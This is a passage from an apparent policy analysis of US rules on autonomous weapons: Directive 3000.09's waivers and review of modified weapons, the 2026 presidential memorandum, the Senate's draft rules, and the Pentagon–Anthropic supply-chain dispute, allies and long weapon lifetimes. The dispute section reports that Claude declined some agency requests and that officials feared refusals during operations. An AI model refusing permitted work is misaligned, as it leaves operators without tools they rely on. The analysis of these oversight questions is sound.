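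The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or call for a review once the emergency has passed. The four officials do not have to agree on a waiver request, so if the policy under secretary refused to approve a weapon, the acquisition under secretary could in principle ask the deputy secretary to waive the need for approval. A deputy secretary signed the 2023 directive, so the office that issued the rule can also waive it. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

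Armies need some waiver of this kind, because US troops attacked with a new type of drone shouldn't have to wait for three officials to approve a weapon against it. But weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against drones are mostly exempt from review already, provided an operator supervises them, so the waiver matters mainly for autonomous weapons used to attack.

### A ship-defence system with a new mission

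In a hypothetical case, the US Navy installs a system on a destroyer that tracks incoming missiles and shoots them down unless an operator stops it. The system is autonomous, but it is exempt from the review requirement because an operator supervises it, its targets are missiles and it defends a crewed ship. The Navy is the first to judge whether the system is exempt, because the directive leaves each service to submit the weapons that need approval. The directive calls for acquisition rules that require the Navy to document this judgment, ideally before development and again before fielding.

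Five years later the Navy replaces the target-recognition software. The new version distinguishes drones from missiles and recognises small boats, but the system's job is still to defend the ship. The Navy could replace every line of the software without senior review, though it would have to retest the system under Section 3. Paragraph 1.2.c(2) lists "system algorithms" first among the changes that can trigger a new review, but it covers only modified versions of autonomous weapons that senior officials have already approved. They never approved this system because it was exempt. Under paragraph 4.1.b, a weapon without an earlier approval needs senior review only if its intended use no longer falls within an exemption.

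The exemption may be hard to apply to small boats because it covers only "materiel" targets, and the directive leaves the meaning of that word to the Pentagon's dictionary. If the Navy wants the system to fire at crewed boats, somebody will have to decide whether the target is the boat or its crew.

Then the Navy changes the mission. The destroyer will patrol a strait, where the system will find and sink enemy drone boats up to 30 km away before they attack. This is no longer local defence against an attempted attack, so the Navy must get approval before formal development of the new version and again before fielding it. The system has lost its exemption and has no earlier approval, so this requirement applies whether or not the change is "substantial". The Navy would also need approval to use the existing system in this way without changing its software.

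Some missions would be harder to classify. If the destroyer escorted oil tankers and shot down missiles aimed at them, the Navy could argue that this was still "networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel". But the exemption also includes the word "local", which is hard to apply to a tanker 20 km away.

Suppose the three officials approve the patrol mission for use against drone boats in open water. The test in paragraph 1.2.c(2) applies only after this approval. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, so that it falls outside the approval.

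The directive does not name an official who decides whether a difference is substantial. The Navy, which wants the upgrade, judges first. The working group, drawn from the policy, legal, testing and other offices, can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if the Navy asks. The directive also does not require the Navy to record why it thought a change was minor, although it does call for a record when a weapon is exempt.

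The word "substantially" is hard to apply to software that learns from data. Suppose the Navy retrains the system, and it now recognises 96% of drone boats, up from 90%, but mistakes a fishing boat for a drone boat once in 200 encounters instead of once in 1,000. On a patrol that passes 400 fishing boats, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.4 to 2. An engineer could truthfully say that the algorithm was the same and only the training data had changed, but the fishing crews would probably consider the change substantial because they would face five times the risk of being misidentified.

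Gradual change is easier to deal with, because the directive's standard for comparison is the version officials approved, not last month's. Suppose each monthly update changes how the system classifies 3% of the objects it sees. No single update looks important, but if none reverses an earlier one, after a year the system could classify about 31% of objects differently from the approved version. The Navy would notice this if it kept a copy of the approved version and ran both versions on the same data.

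Whether a later change needs a new review also depends on how broadly the officials worded the original approval. Approval for use against "surface threats" would cover almost any later change, but if the approval covered only uncrewed boats in open water at least 20 km from shore, the Navy would have to seek new approval before using the system near a harbour. An update that corrects a fault would normally stay within the approval and need only retesting. This is reasonable, since sending every correction to three senior officials would discourage the services from making corrections.

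The paragraph applies only to "modified versions", so it seems to miss cases where the enemy changes its countermeasures but the Navy modifies nothing. The enemy might, for example, start disguising its drone boats as fishing boats. The monitoring rule in Section 3 should lead to more testing, but the three officials might never hear about it.

In September 2026 Hegseth set a similar threshold for safety reviews in a memo on counter-drone systems. It bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November. The memo does not alter senior review, but a ship-defence system that shoots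 down drones could be subject to both kinds of review. An official who rejects a request under the memo must sign an explanation, but the directive requires no explanation from an official who decides that a change is too small for senior review.

### What the public knows about actual reviews

The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many weapons the three officials have approved or refused, or whether any modified weapon has come back to them for review.

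There may be innocent reasons for this. Few weapons may need the review if most of those that can fire by themselves defend ships and bases. The terms of an approval might also tell an enemy what a weapon can do and where. But without a public example of the rule's use, a foreign government has little basis for judging how strictly the Pentagon applies it. Publishing a single refusal, with the technical details removed, would probably be more convincing than publishing more procedures.

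Officials have not always described the directive accurately. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". A person is usually said to be "in the loop" when he or she selects each target, which the directive does not require. It requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, which the Congressional Research Service explains as broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The official may have meant this looser involvement, but a foreign diplomat could easily take the statement as a promise that a person will select each target.

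### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. The memorandum says the yearly review should take account of the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". It also says the directive should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and be consistent with the administration's wider policy. That policy calls for both rapid deployment and rigorous testing, so it does not settle what should happen to senior review. The memorandum does not mention the exemptions, the waiver or the review of modified weapons.

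Trump also used the memorandum to rescind the Biden White House's 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* and its "associated guidance". The 2024 document had set out how agencies should use AI in national security systems while protecting human rights, privacy and safety. Directive 3000.09 predated it and did not depend on it, so the directive survived. Still, a new president canceled his predecessor's policy on military AI in one sentence, and a defense secretary could replace the directive almost as easily.

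The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. On 13 August the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still dated Directive 3000.09 to 25 January 2023 and showed no changes, but the Pentagon then had three weeks left. No new version had become public by early December. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the deadlines for setting up a new headquarters that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts together by October 2027. The Pentagon must issue guidance to the forces by 4 December and nominate a commander by 7 January. Vincent lists no deadline for a new directive, though a memo about a headquarters need not mention one.

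Most likely, the update is late and the 2023 rules remain in force. The Pentagon published the 2023 directive and would have to notify Congress of any change. It could still have issued new rules in secret, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex on sensitive issues. Nobody outside the government can hold the Pentagon to the deadline, because the memorandum expressly creates no enforceable rights. The 2023 rules may therefore have lasted this long only because the Pentagon has been slow to replace them.

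### Two readings of yearly review

One view is that a yearly review keeps the rules fit for new technology. Rocco, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the memorandum for updating military AI policy, as the title *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* suggests. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to adopt AI faster while assuring that fielded systems are robust, steerable and controllable. Pentagon officials had already acknowledged in 2023 that the directive would need revising as technology changes, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023).

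A review could clarify whether the 2023 text counts retraining as a change to an algorithm, and whether it allows a swarm to pursue tanks that have scattered. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing national security AI, which might let an inspector check whether testing is "appropriate".

The other view is that the Pentagon will use the reviews to loosen the rules. The privacy group EPIC took this view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), and Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, worried that a hurried rewrite would weaken safeguards against friendly fire. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* discusses the order alongside the Pentagon's demand that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, a demand that implied the department would reassess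 its earlier restraints. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with an outside regulator.

Critics suspected something similar in 2023, when a Democratic administration revised the directive. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new version seemed designed to ease autonomous weapons into the arsenal. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the risks, but wrote that it did not radically change the 2012 policy. Lawfare judged that the substance was much the same and that the text was clearer about which weapons need extra scrutiny. The 2023 revision is therefore a reason not to assume that every revision weakens the directive. Horowitz, who oversaw that revision, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the next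 one because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He also said the current text was drafted to adapt to new technology, which makes a rewrite within 90 days look less urgent.

Even so, frequent review gives officials more opportunities to drop a rule. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance at each review that they abandon the requirement to review modified weapons. The requirement then has about a 60% chance of surviving ten yearly reviews, compared with 95% for a single review in ten years. Officials could also restore the requirement a year later, or strengthen it, so the calculation does not show that yearly review makes the rules weaker on average. Yearly review does make the rules harder to predict, and therefore harder for other governments to rely on.

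Because approvals do not expire, stricter approval standards would apply only to weapons reviewed after the change. But if the Pentagon relaxed the test for modified weapons, the looser test would apply to every approved weapon at its next upgrade. Expiry dates on approvals would reduce this imbalance.

When the new directive appears, readers will be able to judge it by particular clauses. The changes in the table are invented.

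| 2023 rule | A change that would keep it up to date | A change that would loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| New review if a modified weapon "substantially" differs | Require the services to record why they thought a change was minor | Count only a new mission, however much the software changes |
| Exemption for local defence | Require a record of mistaken shots by exempt weapons | Extend the exemption to any mission that commanders call defensive |
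| Waiver for urgent need | Add an end date and a later review | Let commanders in the field grant it |
| Approval without an expiry date | Require a new look every five years | Let one approval cover a whole family of weapons |
| Ability to disengage or deactivate AI | Require tests with the radio link down | Require only "corrective action as needed" |

The last phrase comes from the memorandum's definition of a controllable system, which contains nothing about switching a system off. The Pentagon could replace the 2020 principle in the directive with that definition, dropping the promise to be able to deactivate its AI, and still describe the change as aligning the directive with the president's policy.

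## Laws, suppliers and allies as checks on a government's own rules

The Pentagon could write such a change into Directive 3000.09 without anyone's permission, which is why the sceptic thinks the American promise is easy to cancel. But how hard it is to cancel also depends on people outside the Pentagon, including members of Congress, software suppliers, allied governments and judges. In 2026, several of them tried to limit what the Pentagon could do with military AI, with mixed results.

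### What Congress already requires

Congress passes a defence authorisation act nearly every year, and three recent ones deal with autonomous weapons. Section 251 of the act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change to the directive. Section 1066 of the act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2026 added a requirement to report waivers. If the Pentagon complies, some members of Congress know far more than the public about which weapons senior officials have approved.

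These duties give Congress information but no power to block a change. The 30-day deadline starts when the change is made, so a defense secretary could drop the review of modified weapons today and explain why next month. Still, the committees can call officials to a hearing or write a limit into the next year's act, and a secretary who expects that has some reason to hesitate.

Members of Congress can also question a change before it is made. On 12 June 2026, a week after the president ordered the rewrite, Gallego (2026) sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. He wanted to know how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including attacks based on an AI system's recommendations. He also asked whether the Pentagon had considered that an enemy might trick American weapons into killing friendly troops or civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would restrict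 or close its bases and airspace to US forces. Neither man seems to have published a reply, if Hegseth sent one.

Officials have no duty to answer a senator's letter, and Gallego's party was in the minority. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a defence policy briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Committees can subpoena witnesses who ignore letters, and Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised more public testimony from senior officials.

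### The rules a Senate panel approved

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the act for fiscal 2027 that would turn much of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would require that operators be able to supervise the weapons, intervene and take manual control, and that the systems record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. Senior review would become a legal requirement. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses, and could not use AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to stop autonomous weapons.

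Most of this came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft. The text released by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would require that humans have a way to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior". Covering illegal behaviour would partly close the gap in the Pentagon's 2020 principle, which covers only unintended behaviour. The bill's requirement for human judgment would also cover AI that supports weapons, subject to exemptions, so it might apply to some of the targeting software that the directive leaves out.

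Much would depend on money. The Pentagon's testing office would have to make sure these systems work under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. On 14 July a motion for the full Senate to begin considering it won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed, and the Senate has not taken it up since. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212. In late November negotiators were still working on a compromise, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*, and it is unclear whether the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons will be in it. If Congress does not finish by 3 January, both bills expire. Reed is in line to chair the committee after that, so the rules would probably return, but the president could veto them.

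The negotiators are also discussing a "right to repair", which would give the armed services more power to fix their own equipment. This would help an army that has found a fault in a drone but has no contractual right to alter its software. Both houses included versions in their bills (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*), but the House committee's Republican chair doubts that it will survive.

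### What a statute adds

A deputy secretary can rewrite a directive with a signature, but repealing a statute requires a majority vote in both houses and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. This takes time and happens mostly in public, which gives opponents a chance to organise. Congress can also punish officials who ignore a statute. Field notes that the Senate's bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, a small penalty but one the responsible person would notice.

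The same hurdles also make a statute hard to pass. Fifty senators wanted to take up the 2027 bill but could not.

Statutes also have weak points. Congress passes a defence act almost every year, so a sentence repealing a safeguard can pass in a thousand-page bill that most members feel they must support. Congress often allows waivers too, and generous terms can weaken a safeguard. For example, the new AI directive at the Department of Homeland Security, which is outside the Pentagon, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, complained in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that such a waiver needs no notice to Congress and never expires. The Pentagon must at least tell Congress about its own waivers.

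An administration may also look for a way around Congress. Hegseth's proposed headquarters for autonomous warfare needs legislation to become a full combatant command. But a November memo obtained by Vincent, which sets the headquarters' deadlines, says that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

If the Pentagon broke a statute on autonomous weapons, it is unclear who could sue. The victims of a strike would have the strongest grievance, but American judges are reluctant to review military operations. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a lawsuit by the owners of a Sudanese factory destroyed by American cruise missiles in 1998, ruling that the decision to strike was a political question. Congress would mostly have to enforce the statute itself, through hearings and its control of funding.

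### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can write limits into their contracts. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with the company in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude in either of the ways Anthropic wanted to exclude. On that account, the two sides disagreed mainly about who had the right to rule those uses out.

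President Trump said the United States would never let Anthropic "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. On 27 February 2026 he ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label officials had mostly kept for hostile or compromised suppliers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military.

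Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| Law | Whose interference counts as a risk | Court | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title 10, section 3252 | An "adversary" | Federal trial court in San Francisco | 27 August 2026: unlawful, with a permanent injunction |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | "Any person" | Federal appeals court in Washington | 25 September 2026: upheld by 2 votes to 1; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

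The San Francisco judge called the government's record "slim". She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The Washington judges had already refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war. In September the majority held that Hegseth's decision was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes evidence that Claude had declined to help researchers at one agency with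 some of their questions, and that the company had called a possible operation a violation of its terms. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the software refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority did not require proof that Anthropic meant any harm, but the dissenting judge thought the law did.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm openly critical of the ruling, notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's special version of Claude after delivery. The government also kept using that version after the designation, though this may only show how long an organisation needs to replace a tool it relies on.

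Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

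### Can a supplier bind a state?

The president's June memorandum leaves suppliers little room to set limits. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies. Contracts must also ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a national security AI system, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

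A commander would want that second clause, because nobody should have to fight with a weapon that its supplier can switch off. But suppose a supplier discovers that its model confuses ambulances with troop carriers. Under the clause, it should not be able to withdraw or correct the model on its own, and would have to persuade the military to accept the correction. If the military preferred a faulty tool to none, the supplier could do little more than complain.

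Even without the memorandum, a contract term is a weak limit on a state. The supplier may never learn how a classified unit uses its software, and the state can buy from someone else. Suppose five companies sell models that are good enough, and each independently has a 60% chance of insisting on a ban on autonomous weapons. The chance that all five insist is only about 8%, and the Pentagon needs only one that does not. After what happened to Anthropic, the others are probably less likely to insist.

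A company can impose a firmer limit by training a model to refuse certain tasks. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the court's majority thought Claude's training alone could constrain military operations, even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. Such training works like Schelling's time lock. But a refusal at the wrong moment is also a failure of control, such as when a crew cannot get its air-defence software to work during an attack.

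### Should a supplier bind a state?

Voters can remove a government that fields weapons they object to, but not a company's directors. Thayer (2026) argues the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the president. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business", but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product. An elected government might also have good reasons, possibly secret ones, for a use that alarms the company's staff.

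The argument for Anthropic is that it offered a product on certain terms, as sellers do, and the Pentagon could have refused them and bought elsewhere. Someone who agrees with Thayer about control can still think that banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic went much too far. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection would now count as a supply-chain risk.

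The government has the better argument on the narrower question of who should set the limits. A company's terms may change with its owners or its need for revenue, so a foreign government could not rely on them for the thirty years a weapon might be in service. These limits belong in legislation, where voters can at least find out who supported them.

Anthropic may have had more effect by drawing attention to the problem. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects the dispute with the Senate committee's draft, the committee's first attempt to regulate this area. On 20 November 2026 Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House "immediately" when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged. The order may make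 it harder for other suppliers to raise concerns. A committee could still question an engineer about a fault, but the White House would know in advance.

The dispute also gave other governments some evidence about the Pentagon, whose officials would not put their stated intentions in a contract and punished the company that asked them to. They may have objected only to a supplier setting the terms. But a cautious rival would notice that the Pentagon gave up a tool it was using in a war rather than make the promise.

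### What allies can withhold

NATO cannot penalise a member that ignores its AI principles, and it decides by consensus, so the United States can block any joint criticism of its own weapons. Allies have more influence through what American forces need from them, such as the bases and overflight that Gallego's letter stressed. Allies do sometimes refuse these. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament did not approve letting American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory, so the Pentagon had to change its plans.

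Cluster munitions are a closer comparison, because Turkey objected to a war rather than a weapon. Countries that joined the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions must discourage others from using them, but may still fight alongside states that do. After Britain signed, the United States, which did not, agreed to remove its stocks from British territory. Allied pressure changed where the United States stored the weapons but did not persuade it to give them up, and in 2023 it sent some to Ukraine.

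An ally that hosts American drones could similarly ask what they do when jamming cuts their radio link, and refuse to let them fly if it disliked the answer. But it would need to know the drones were there. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon briefs allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and how often.

Allies also investigate accidents that involve their own people. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado in 2003 publicly criticized an American weapon and the training of the weapon's crew. The United States might not have been so open. But an ally that depends on American protection may hesitate to criticize it too strongly, just as some governments hesitated to sign anything at A Coruña.

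Courts in allied countries sometimes restrict arms exports more than their governments want. In February 2024 an appeals court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to stop sending F-35 parts to Israel because of the risk that Israel would use the planes to violate the law of war in Gaza. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the decision belonged to the minister, but told the government to reassess the export licence. The case concerned how another state used its aircraft, not software, but a similar case could one day interrupt the supply of parts for a drone that several countries build together.

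### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, is international law's closest equivalent to senior review. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would be illegal in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, China and nearly all of NATO. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey have not, so the article does not bind them.

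American lawyers review new weapons anyway, under the Pentagon's own rules. Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone systems generally gives them 10 days once they have the necessary information, according to the Pentagon release that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That may be enough time to review a familiar radio jammer, but it is short for software that classifies objects in the air over an airport.

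Article 36 does not define "new", so it is uncertain whether it covers later changes to software. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews would include an existing weapon that a state modifies in a way that alters its function, and a weapon that changes after passing a review. Trivial software fixes would not need a new review. But if retraining makes a ship's defence system mistake fishing boats for drone boats five times as often, as in the earlier example, the lawyers who approved the first version should look again, because the error rate they relied on is no longer accurate. Whether they do depends on the state. No international body checks, states do not have to publish their reviews, and only a minority are known to have a regular procedure.

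An Article 36 review also assesses whether a weapon is lawful, not whether its owner can stop it. A loitering munition that nobody can call back might pass the review if the state planned to use it only over open sea. A foreign government therefore learns little from a successful review about whether the weapon is governable.

### Britain's own rules

Britain has joined the protocol and carries out these reviews. Its defence ministry also published a policy for military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, in 2022. The policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". The policy does not require a person to watch each attack, because the ministry thought real-time supervision could be an unnecessary handicap, for instance against very fast missiles.

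Parliament has little control over this policy. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. A British statute would also protect a safeguard less well than an American one, since a government with a solid Commons majority can usually repeal it.

British ministers can replace the 2022 policy whenever they like, but to end the Article 36 duty to review new weapons, they would have to withdraw from the protocol, which takes a year. If Britain were at war when the year ended, the duty would last until the war was over.

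## Weapons that stay in service longer than the governments that made the promises

Every minister in the British government that published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* in 2022 had left office by July 2024, but the weapons the policy covers may serve for decades. The sceptic's third premise is that leaders make promises about weapons that later governments will still be operating, and those governments may care little about a reputation their predecessors staked.

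### How long weapons serve

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship, can find, track and fire at a target by itself. The aircraft carrier Coral Sea received the first complete installation in 1980, according to Military Wiki's *Phalanx CIWS*. Eight presidents have held office since then, and Phalanx had been at sea for 32 years when the Pentagon wrote its first directive on autonomous weapons. General Dynamics (2024) still advertised the gun's "completely autonomous" operation in its sales brochure.

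Aegis, the US Navy's system of radars, computers and missiles for defending ships against air attack, can also be set to fire automatically. It entered service in 1983 on the cruiser Ticonderoga. The Navy retired that ship in 2004 but still fits Aegis to new destroyers. The Army fielded Patriot in the mid-1980s, and the successor planners expected by about 2015 never entered American service.

The B-52 bomber is much less automated, but it has an unusually long history of upgrades. It entered service in 1955 with a projected life of 20 years, and the Air Force now expects to fly it through 2050, according to GAO's *B-52 Bomber* (2026). Americans will vote in six more presidential elections before then. The planes still flying are B-52Hs, a version that dates from 1961, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. to Analyze Options for New Bomber*.

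| System | Entered US service | Age in 2026 | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | 1980 | 46 | Still on the market in 2024 |
| Aegis | 1983 | 43 | The Navy is fitting it to new destroyers |
| Patriot | Mid-1980s | About 40 | Its expected successor never arrived |
| B-52 | 1955 | 71 | The Air Force plans to fly it through 2050 |

Lists of famous long-serving weapons exaggerate how long weapons usually last. GAO reports that only 76 of the 744 B-52s remain. Governments also cancel automated weapons that perform badly. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, a radar-directed anti-aircraft gun, after poor tests, when the Army had only about 50. But armies tend to keep the weapons they find most useful. Units come to depend on those weapons, and promises to correct them have to last longest.

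### Why an old weapon is hard to change

Weapons can still be revised during long service. The Federation of American Scientists describes how one upgrade of Phalanx, a ship-defence gun, replaced an obsolete computer, improved the software's aim against manoeuvring targets and added a way to test the system end to end. A later upgrade added an infrared camera so that the gun could also fire at small boats and slow helicopters. The original design was for missiles and fixed-wing aircraft, according to a U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet, so the Navy widened the range of targets, much as in the invented case of the destroyer.

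Most of these changes made the gun better at fighting, which helps explain why the Navy paid for them. A change that only makes a weapon less likely to hit the wrong boat has to compete for the same money, and the people it protects may be foreign fishermen.

An owner who wants to correct an old weapon may not have the right to alter its software, or may not have the source code, the text that programmers write and edit. Over thirty years, the code can also be lost as companies merge or close. Without the code, engineers have to work out how the software behaves by studying it as it runs, which is slow and leaves them unsure what else a change will affect.

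Militaries may be repeating this mistake with AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on GAO's October 2026 audit, reports that the Air Force complained in its reply to GAO that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Separately, GAO found that the Pentagon and three other agencies were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. An Army official may well forget to buy the right to retrain a model a year after a Navy official regretted the same omission.

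Parts also run out. GAO reports that the Air Force is already struggling to find enough parts for the B-52's current engines. For software, the equivalent is a chip that nobody makes any more or an operating system that its maker no longer patches.

Retesting is slow and expensive. The B-52's new engines fell three years behind schedule in 2024, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Scales Back B-52 Radar Upgrade Program, Plans New Engine Testing* reports that the re-engined plane will probably not finish initial operational testing until 2032. The Air Force plans to start producing the engines before the critical flight tests, which GAO says raises the risk that they will not work as intended. An army with a software correction ready and a year of tests ahead will face the same temptation to proceed before testing is complete.

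The testing cost per weapon also rises as a fleet shrinks. If a full test costs the Air Force $30 million regardless of fleet size, that is about $40,000 per plane for 744 bombers and about $395,000 per plane for 76. Each remaining bomber also has fewer years of service left to justify the expense, so the owner of an old fleet has more reason to live with a fault.

Crews and commanders build their habits around a weapon. A change in when the software asks for confirmation may require new manuals, drills and training for the crew and for neighbouring units that plan around the weapon. During the change, some units will have the old version and some the new. After the Patriot shootdown in March 2003, a new standing order was supposed to add human control, but according to Hawley it changed what a familiar command did and contributed to another death.

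The lack of a substitute makes these problems worse. The Air Force is buying a new stealth bomber, the B-21, but it does not plan to start studying a heavy bomber to follow it until fiscal 2027, Arms Control Today reports. Until the Air Force has enough new planes, grounding every B-52 over a software fault would leave it without much of its bomber force.

Finally, some copies belong to other countries. Of the 37 Phalanx systems in the first production orders, 23 were for the US Navy and 14 were for foreign buyers. A seller can offer a correction and can withhold parts or updates, but it cannot order a foreign navy to install anything. Withholding parts may not take a weapon out of service either. The United States sold F-14 fighters to Iran before the 1979 revolution and then cut off supplies, but Iran kept some of them flying for more than four decades. A US promise to withdraw a faulty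 weapon therefore covers only the copies the United States still owns.

### Software that learns from examples

Programmers write the rules of traditional software by hand, but in machine learning they show a program many examples and let it adjust itself until its answers are mostly right. Such software has the problems described above and some of its own.

An AI program's performance can decline even if nobody changes it, because conditions in the field stop resembling the examples it was trained on. Suppose a program correctly identifies 95% of enemy vehicles when an army fields it, and loses 2 percentage points a month as the enemy adds camouflage and anti-drone cages. If the army considers anything under 80% unsafe, the program falls below that limit in the eighth month. An army that tests once a year finds out at the end of month twelve, when accuracy is down to 71% and it has been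 using the program below its own limit for about four and a half months.

Hand-written software also goes out of date, as the Phalanx upgrade against manoeuvring targets suggests. But an engineer who has the code can read a rule and see which assumption no longer holds. A trained network stores what it has learned in millions of numbers, and usually no single number represents a particular vehicle. The first sign that the network is out of date may be a series of wrong answers, which somebody has to notice and report.

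Engineers can retrain the program on pictures of the new vehicles, but this can make it worse at recognising old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. They can usually reduce the problem by training on old and new examples together, provided that the owner still has the old examples and the right to use them. A contract that leaves the data with the supplier can therefore prevent the army from correcting the model even when it has a copy.

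New models may also arrive faster than an army can test them. Suppose a supplier releases one every four months and a proper test takes nine. By the time the army approves a model, two newer versions are on sale. The army can field the latest version before it has finished testing, or always use an older one, which the supplier may soon stop supporting. A careful army would accept being two versions behind. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, which set new timelines for AI development, pushes officials the other way.

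### The audit of October 2026

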